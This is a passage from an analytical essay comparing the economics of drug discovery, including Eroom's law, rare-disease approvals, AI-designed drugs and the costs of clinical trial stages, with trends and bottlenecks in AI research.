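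The Century of Biology reports that drugs whose mechanism has genetic support are about two to three times as likely to succeed. The effect on the industry depends on how many such drugs there are. If a quarter of all candidates had genetic support and succeeded 25% of the time, while the others succeeded 10% of the time, the overall success rate would be about 14%. Approvals would be less than 40% higher than if no candidates had that support. This calculation leaves out candidates that companies may have tried only because of genetic evidence.

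Since the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, the US government has subsidised research on rare diseases, defined as those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. *Evidence available and used by the Food and Drug Administration* explains that the Act waives application fees, offers tax credits and protects a drug from copies for seven years. The number of drugs that qualified for these benefits roughly doubled each decade until 2000, then nearly tripled in the next ten years.

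The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 can't by itself explain a change around 2010. Its tax credit has since fallen from 50% of trial costs to 25%, yet half of the drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases. The subsidies probably mattered more once researchers knew what to target. *Trends, lag and characteristics of rare disease drug approval* reports that about 80% of rare diseases are genetic, and sequencing made their causes much easier to find. Many of these diseases also had no treatment, so a new drug did not have to beat a cheap generic.

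Regulators made approval easier as well. Of the 46 drugs approved in 2025, 33 went through at least one of the FDA's programmes for speeding up development or review. HCPLive's *FDA News Recap* (2026) notes that the rare-disease approvals of early 2026 often rested on surrogate outcomes, laboratory measurements that stand in for how patients feel or how long they live. A company can measure a chemical in the blood within months, but showing that patients live longer may take years. Accepting a surrogate that predicts these outcomes poorly makes approval cheaper without making the drug any better. Nobody has worked out how much of the improvement since 2010 comes from this.

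Targeted cancer drugs began to appear well before the trend turned. *Cancer medicines*, a commentary on the business of cancer treatment, even dates the reversal to the 1990s. But the number of new drugs per dollar kept falling for another decade, so the early successes may have raised the industry's income and hopes long before they much affected its output.

### What a count of approvals hides

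Approvals roughly doubled after 2010, but Scannell reports that the number of eligible patients per drug fell. If that number had halved, twice as many drugs would have reached the same total number of patients as before.

The 2025 approvals show how the count can grow. Five of the 46 treat lung cancers with particular molecular features, and two of those five are for tumours with mutations in the same gene, HER2. Another of the 46 is Keytruda Qlex, an under-the-skin injection of pembrolizumab, a cancer drug sold since 2014. Its novel ingredient is an enzyme that helps the body absorb the pembrolizumab.

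The count of new drugs also leaves out other useful work. *Biotech questions* points out that it excludes new uses of old drugs, although Humira has FDA approval for nine conditions. It also excludes gene therapies and vaccines, which a different part of the agency handles. Including them brings the number of novel products in 2025 to 58.

The gene therapy Lenmeldy is an extreme example of the shift to small groups of patients. It treats metachromatic leukodystrophy, an inherited disease of the nervous system that affects about 50 newborns a year in the United States, and its list price is $4.25 million. If a treatment costs $1 billion to develop and 50 patients a year receive it for 12 years, each patient's share of the development cost is about $1.7 million. The same cost spread over a million patients would be $1,000 each.

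Counting patients instead of drugs would not solve the problem, because patients in small groups can benefit much more. If 100,000 people take a drug that prevents one heart attack for every 100 users, it helps 1,000 of them. If only 5,000 people take a drug that shrinks tumours in an extra 45 of every 100, it helps 2,250. A better measure would be how much longer and healthier life each research dollar buys, but *Biotech questions* identifies no such analysis. Drug research may therefore have improved considerably since 2010 by the standard that matters most, or it may have continued to decline.

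### Extending a trend line

Someone who extended Eroom's law from 2010 would have expected a new drug to cost about 3.4 times as much by 2026. That forecast was less safe than sixty years of data made it look, because the smooth trend combined several causes that might not all continue, and it depended on research budgets that kept growing.

AI trends cover fewer years than Eroom's law but more doublings. The cost of training the largest models grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, for a total of more than a thousandfold, or ten doublings. Eroom's law stopped after between six and seven. A long run of doublings is some evidence that a process is robust, but it also brings the process closer to whatever limits it.

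Drug costs stopped climbing at the old rate after 2010, but they remained far above their 1950 level. Similarly, if the cost of the next gain in AI stopped rising now, developers would still have to pay the current price for it.

The trend in drug research also changed partly because researchers moved to different problems. Extrapolating a trend assumes that they will keep working on much the same mix. When one kind of problem becomes too expensive, they can switch to another, and the cost per success may then stabilise even though the original problem is as hard as ever. Advanced Alzheimer's disease, for example, still has few good drugs.

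### Proofs and other work that a computer can check

AI developers have concentrated on mathematics and code partly because success is easy to recognise there, as it was for Pfizer in patients with the ALK fusion. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by its AI that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions, each involving three variables, can all be true together. Under the hypothesis, any method for solving 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a computer had checked the proof, and researchers found simpler versions within days.

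On the same day, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof the following month. They also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on, a fault that proof checkers cannot detect.

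These are major results, and in one respect they have wider effects than a drug for a rare disease, because anyone can build on a theorem. Crizotinib, for example, does nothing for most lung cancer patients. Many published results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and they all lost that support at once.

The proofs are weaker evidence, though, of what AI can do outside mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the model that scored below chance in Sarah Wang's November rerun of the test on safety research proposals, which would be hard to predict from the company's achievements in mathematics a month earlier. Some progress does carry over, as shown by scores on freelance projects, which rose but were still low.

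Whether gains on checkable tasks should count the same as other gains depends on what the count is for. Suppose that in one year models gain 20 points on tasks a computer can check and 2 points on tasks that need human judgement. An index that weights the two equally rises by 11 points. For a business whose work is four-fifths judgement, the relevant gain is

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.6 points

At the same development cost, each point is about twice as expensive for that business as the index implies. A software company might reasonably use the opposite weights and conclude that progress is cheap. Both would learn more from seeing the two gains reported separately than from a single average, just as the number of approvals is more informative alongside the number of patients each drug could treat.

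The boundary between the two kinds of task can also move. Lung cancer used to be treated as one common disease, and it was hard to treat. Genetic tests then split part of it into several smaller diseases with clear targets. Something similar is happening in software security. Experts have usually had to judge whether a program is secure, because tests can't cover every possible input. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Proving the correctness of a single operating system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years.

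Each of those proofs covers only a property that someone could state exactly, for example that a program will not crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. Nobody knows how to define good open-ended work that exactly. Drug researchers faced a similar limit. Scannell notes that genetic methods have helped much less with common diseases in which no single gene plays a large part, and those diseases affect most patients.

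## AI-designed drugs and the cost of clinical trials

AI is the latest tool that drug companies hope will make research cheaper. Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, according to *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026). DNA sequencing and mass screening raised similar hopes, but the cost of developing a new drug kept rising.

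So far AI has made it much faster to find molecules worth testing in people. It has not clearly raised the share of those molecules that turn out to help patients, and much of the cost of each successful drug comes from the ones that fail. AI research could run into a similar problem if AI speeds up some stages of the work while others stay slow.

### What AI does at each stage

Daphne Koller, a computer scientist who founded the drug company insitro, divides drug discovery into three tasks: getting from a disease to the mechanism behind it, from the mechanism to a drug that acts on it, and from the drug to the patients it will help. Shaywitz (2026) writes in *AI in Drug R&D* that much of AI's most visible progress has been on the second task.

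Santoro (2026) reports that Absci can design a working antibody after testing fewer than a hundred candidates, whereas older methods screened millions of compounds. In *Evolving Drug Discovery*, Kazimi (2026) describes more routine uses of AI at Nimbus Therapeutics, the company he runs. Its chemists choose which compounds to make using predictions of how the body will absorb and break them down. One team built a custom model in nine days to fix a molecule that might have disturbed the heart's rhythm.

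Insilico Medicine used AI for the first task as well. Its software identified an enzyme called TNIK as a possible cause of the lung scarring in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease, then generated molecules to block the enzyme. One of them became the drug rentosertib. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a candidate for formal safety tests took about 18 months. Santoro says the same work used to take four to six years. Insilico puts its own cost at about $2.6 million.

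In the trials themselves, AI can help to find suitable patients, choose hospitals, clean data and draft documents for regulators. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to an essay by Koller, estimates how much time this could save between choosing a candidate and launching the drug:

| Part of the timeline | Months | Months AI might remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation for the first human trial | 12 | 1.2 to 3.0 |
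| Opening trial sites, recruiting, cleaning data | 26 | 10.4 to 15.6 |
| Treating and following patients | 54 | 0 |
| Regulatory review | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 108 | 11.6 to 18.6 |

The saving is 11 to 17%, but the estimate excludes discovery, where AI has saved the most time. If discovery also takes 18 months instead of four to six years, the path from target to launch becomes between a quarter and two-fifths shorter. The effect on cost is smaller, because most candidates still fail.

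### Why a molecule that binds is not yet a drug

Public databases list more than a million biologically active ligands (molecules that bind to a protein), while marketed drugs number only in the thousands. Shaywitz takes this comparison from Bender and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery that he co-wrote with Scannell and others.

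A drug has to bind its target, reach the right tissue in sufficient quantity, avoid affecting most other proteins, cause only tolerable harm and treat the disease. An AI system that produces ten times as many molecules that bind a target therefore won't necessarily produce ten times as many drugs, or any more at all.

Chemists have largely removed one of these obstacles before. In 1991, poor absorption and related problems caused about 40% of drug failures. By 2000 the share was about 10%, because companies had begun testing for them early and in bulk. Deep Phenotype notes that failures from lack of effect did not improve over the same period. The cost of a new drug also kept rising. This episode is probably the closest precedent for what AI is now doing to molecular design.

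### Where a better tool would save the most

Bender and colleagues call the evidence that AI has had a clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited". They modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at each stage of drug development, and found that better success rates in human trials, especially around Phase II, had the largest effect. Much AI work instead focuses on finding ligands, because researchers have plentiful data for that task.

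Szalay reaches a similar conclusion in an essay for the OECD that draws on earlier modelling by Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano. Cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. In the earliest stages, however, running fewer experiments saves more than preventing failures.

An example shows why success rates matter so much. Suppose that finding each candidate and preparing it for trials costs $10 million, a round number. A Phase I trial costs $4 million, and half the drugs pass. Phase II costs $13 million, and 40% pass. Phase III costs $100 million, and half of the drugs that enter it win approval. The Phase I and Phase II costs are Santoro's averages. Santoro's average for a single Phase III trial is $20 million "and often far more", so $100 million allows for several trials or one large one.

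One approval then requires two drugs to enter Phase III, five to enter Phase II and ten to enter Phase I:

10 × $10m + 10 × $4m + 5 × $13m + 2 × $100m = $405m

| Change | Cost per approved drug | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $405 million | |
| Discovery costs half as much | $355 million | 12% |
| Phase I success rises from 50% to 87% | $345 million | 15% |
| Discovery costs nothing | $305 million | 25% |
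| Phase II success rises from 40% to 80% | $303 million | 25% |

With these figures, doubling the Phase II success rate saves as much as making discovery free. Whatever the stages cost, it saves more than halving the cost of discovery, because a company then needs only half as many candidates and also runs half as many Phase I and Phase II trials. Phase III still costs $200 million, since two drugs still have to enter that phase for one to win approval.

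The example leaves out the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. That is one reason its total is well below the average of about $879 million that *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* cites for 2000 to 2018. Including that return would make discovery matter more, because companies pay for discovery first. More importantly, doubling a success rate may be far harder than halving a cost. The example shows which improvement would be worth most, but companies could still be right to start with the one they know how to make.

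Bender and colleagues also object to how researchers judge AI models in this field. Two models can have nearly the same overall accuracy, yet one may be good at spotting the few compounds worth developing and the other at rejecting dangerous ones. Neither model saves money unless it changes a team's decision about which experiment to run or which programme to stop.

### The record in human trials

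According to Santoro, no AI-designed drug had received approval by July 2026. That count depends on what qualifies as "AI-designed". Chemists have used computers to design drugs for decades, and Kazimi notes that the industry still disagrees about what the term covers.

Rentosertib has the most encouraging published result. After a Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico tested the drug in a Phase IIa trial in China, and the results appeared in Nature Medicine in 2025. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the 71 patients had an equal chance of receiving a placebo or any of three doses for 12 weeks, and they kept taking their usual medicines. The trial's main purpose was to check safety. A few patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

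The trial also measured how much air patients could force out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. The gain is striking because patients with this disease normally lose lung capacity. But each group had only about 18 patients. By the formula used earlier for drug trials, a comparison between groups this small can reliably detect only a very large effect, a difference of about 0.95 standard deviations. Because the trial tested three doses, one of them could also look good by luck.

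Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase III trial of rentosertib, and described the trial as the first of its kind for a drug made with generative AI. The company plans to enroll 320 patients, with 52 weeks of treatment, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*. The main outcome is the yearly decline in lung capacity, according to Respiratory Therapy. If half the patients receive a placebo, the trial can reliably detect an effect about a third the size of the smallest one the Phase IIa trial could reliably detect.

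Recruiting for a Phase III trial took about 18 months on average in the late 2010s. At that pace, the last patient in rentosertib's trial would finish treatment around March 2029, and the trial would have taken 30 months, compared with 18 for all of discovery. Rentosertib may also face a better-than-the-Beatles problem. The two older drugs for the disease, nintedanib and pirfenidone, have limited benefits and unpleasant side effects, but Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* reports that they are about to lose patent protection and would be hard to displace.

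Other AI drugs have failed, and for various reasons:

- Recursion stopped work in 2025 on REC-994, its leading AI-discovered drug, after early signs of a benefit did not last. The drug was for a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain.
- Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but it did not get past an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*
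- DSP-1181, a psychiatric drug, appeared safe in Phase I, but its developers dropped it anyway, as *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* recounts.
- Exscientia ended a programme after a competitor's results suggested that drugs of that type had little effect, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*.

Nine in ten drugs fail in trials, so a list of failures proves little without a count of the successes. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues counted both for 75 molecules that AI-focused companies had taken into trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind their percentages. In Phase I, 21 of 24 molecules succeeded (87%), as did 4 of 10 in Phase II.

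The success rates of AI-designed drugs in trials barely support the usual reading, which is that AI makes better molecules but is no better at choosing their targets. The reading is sensible because, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains, Phase I mostly tests the molecule, whereas Phase II tests the choice of target. But the 95% confidence interval for the Phase I rate runs from 68% to 97%. AI drugs are clearly better if compared with the historical rate of 40 to 65% given in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, but not if compared with the FDA's figure of about 70%, which falls within the interval. The Phase II interval runs from 12% to 74%, so AI could have made success in that phase much more or much less likely without anyone being able to tell.

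Bender and colleagues offer another explanation for the good Phase I results. Most AI programmes have worked on familiar targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely whoever designs the molecule.

Even if the Phase I advantage is real, it saves less money than the increase in approvals might suggest. Boston Consulting Group estimated that it would roughly double a drug's overall chance of approval, from 5–10% to 9–18%. In the worked example, the same improvement raises the chance from 10% to 17% but cuts the cost per approved drug by only 15%, because just as many drugs go through Phases II and III for each approval.

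### Better keys for the wrong locks

In Koller's view, the main obstacle is that biologists don't know what drives most diseases. AI is getting better at designing drugs, but insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* warns that many are keys for the "wrong locks". The reasons for past failures support this view. The paper cites a study of 640 drugs that entered pivotal trials between 1998 and 2008, of which 54% failed. Lack of effect caused 57% of the failures and safety problems caused 17%. Preventing every safety failure would have raised the success rate from 46% to 55%, while preventing every failure from lack of effect would have raised it to 77%.

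Koller thinks AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had an unusually easy subject, though optimists often cite it as a sign of what AI will do for biology. Proteins fold in much the same way in all species, so AlphaFold could learn from bacteria and yeast as well as people. Alzheimer's disease is much more specific to humans, and the two most widely used mouse models reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes that occur in patients.

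The missing data would also be expensive to collect. Humans have about 19,400 protein-coding genes and several hundred cell types. Switching off each gene in each cell type would take around 10 million experiments, roughly a thousand times as many as biologists have done. Testing pairs of genes would take at least a thousand times more than that.

Cheaper molecules might make companies less likely to try new targets, since they could use AI to produce still more drugs against the same few proteins. About a quarter of the drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved 37 targets. The number of new targets entering development fell from around 100 a year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024, although the total number of programmes had nearly doubled since 2015.

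Koller has a commercial interest in this argument, because insitro's business is finding disease mechanisms. A drug can also fail for "lack of effect" even when researchers chose the right target, because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue or the trial is badly designed. Better molecules could prevent some of those failures, so the problems of chemistry and biology are less separate than the metaphor of keys and locks suggests.

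Scannell's doubts are partly historical, because someone who expects AI to lower the cost of drugs should be able to explain why earlier advances in tools did not. He also told Lubroth that training AI on data from poor disease models, which have low predictive validity, "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

He also expects the market to respond. If AI makes drug candidates cheap while trials remain scarce and expensive, the companies that control late-stage development may keep most of the savings. Other companies may compete for the same hospitals and patients and push up the price of a trial. An engineer's estimate of what AI will save, like the worked example, ignores both effects.

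### The optimists' case

Dattani and Trefethen's *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines* starts from a remark by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that AI might help cure all disease "within the next decade or so". Deep Phenotype's timeline makes that very hard. Even with its largest time saving, a drug needs about seven and a half years to get from candidate to launch. That would leave researchers about two and a half years to find the right candidate for every disease.

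More modest optimism is easier to defend. Drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, and most AI drug companies are not much older than that. Of the 75 molecules in the 2024 analysis, 67 were still in trials in 2023. The clinical record therefore mostly reflects tools from before 2020 and provides very little evidence of what the AI systems of 2026 can do.

Better human data are also on the way. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, argues that predicting how human cells respond to any disease-causing disturbance is the key to finding targets faster. A 2022 experiment that switched off thousands of genes, one per cell, covered 2.5 million cells from two cell lines. By 2026 the largest genome-wide experiment of that type covered 25.6 million cells in 16 settings. Another project, which exposed cells to about 1,100 different chemicals,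 covered more than 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines. These experiments still capture only a small part of human biology. Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that first find a test that reflects human disease and then use AI to get more out of it.

AstraZeneca's experience shows that success rates can rise substantially. After 2010 the company began to demand stronger evidence that it had the right target, the right patients and enough drug in the right tissue. The share of its candidates that successfully completed Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, so the rise could partly reflect luck or a change in the diseases it worked on. But the rise was nearly fivefold, much larger than any in the worked example, and it came from better decisions about which drugs to develop, which AI might help with.

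Finally, companies may need to reorganise before they benefit much from a new tool. Shaywitz compares AI to electricity in American factories. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts, which made little difference to output. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as they rebuilt factories around small motors at each workstation. Scannell finds the analogy persuasive and suspects that many "AI-native" companies are still at the big-motor stage. But the analogy can also excuse any technology that disappoints, because decades of poor results would be consistent with it.

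Investors seem willing to wait. *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (Dogum, 2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion in November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have both bought small drug research companies. Primack and Rychlewski point to an example of late-stage use of AI, a Phase III cancer trial by Moderna and Merck in which AI chooses the tumour targets for each patient.

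### Slow stages in AI research

The arithmetic of stages applies to any research process, including AI's own. If a stage takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

A hypothetical AI research project takes ten weeks, with five for writing code and analysing results, three for training models and two for evaluating them. If AI did the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the project would take five and a half weeks, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If that work took no time, the project would still take five weeks. Applying the lesson of drug trials to AI research is an inference, but AI agents already do much of the coding at the leading companies, so the remaining stages matter more and more.

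AI research has an advantage over drug research because it gets feedback sooner. Koller points out that a compiler reports certain errors in code almost at once, and researchers can try many ideas on small models within hours. Drug companies need much longer to find out whether a treatment slows Alzheimer's disease.

Large training runs are one stage that could dominate the time and cost of AI development. They can take months, and some improvements show their value only at full scale. Final training runs appear to use only a small share of research computing, but that share would grow if developers had to repeat large runs to test ideas. Developers can shorten a run by using more chips, up to a point, whereas a drug company can't shorten a trial by making a disease progress faster.

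Evaluation in the real world is harder to speed up. It may take a year to learn whether software written by AI stays easy to maintain as it changes, or whether a company that follows an AI system's advice does better than its rivals. A developer could test a hundred versions of a model at the same time, but it would have to wait a year for results it could use to design the next hundred.
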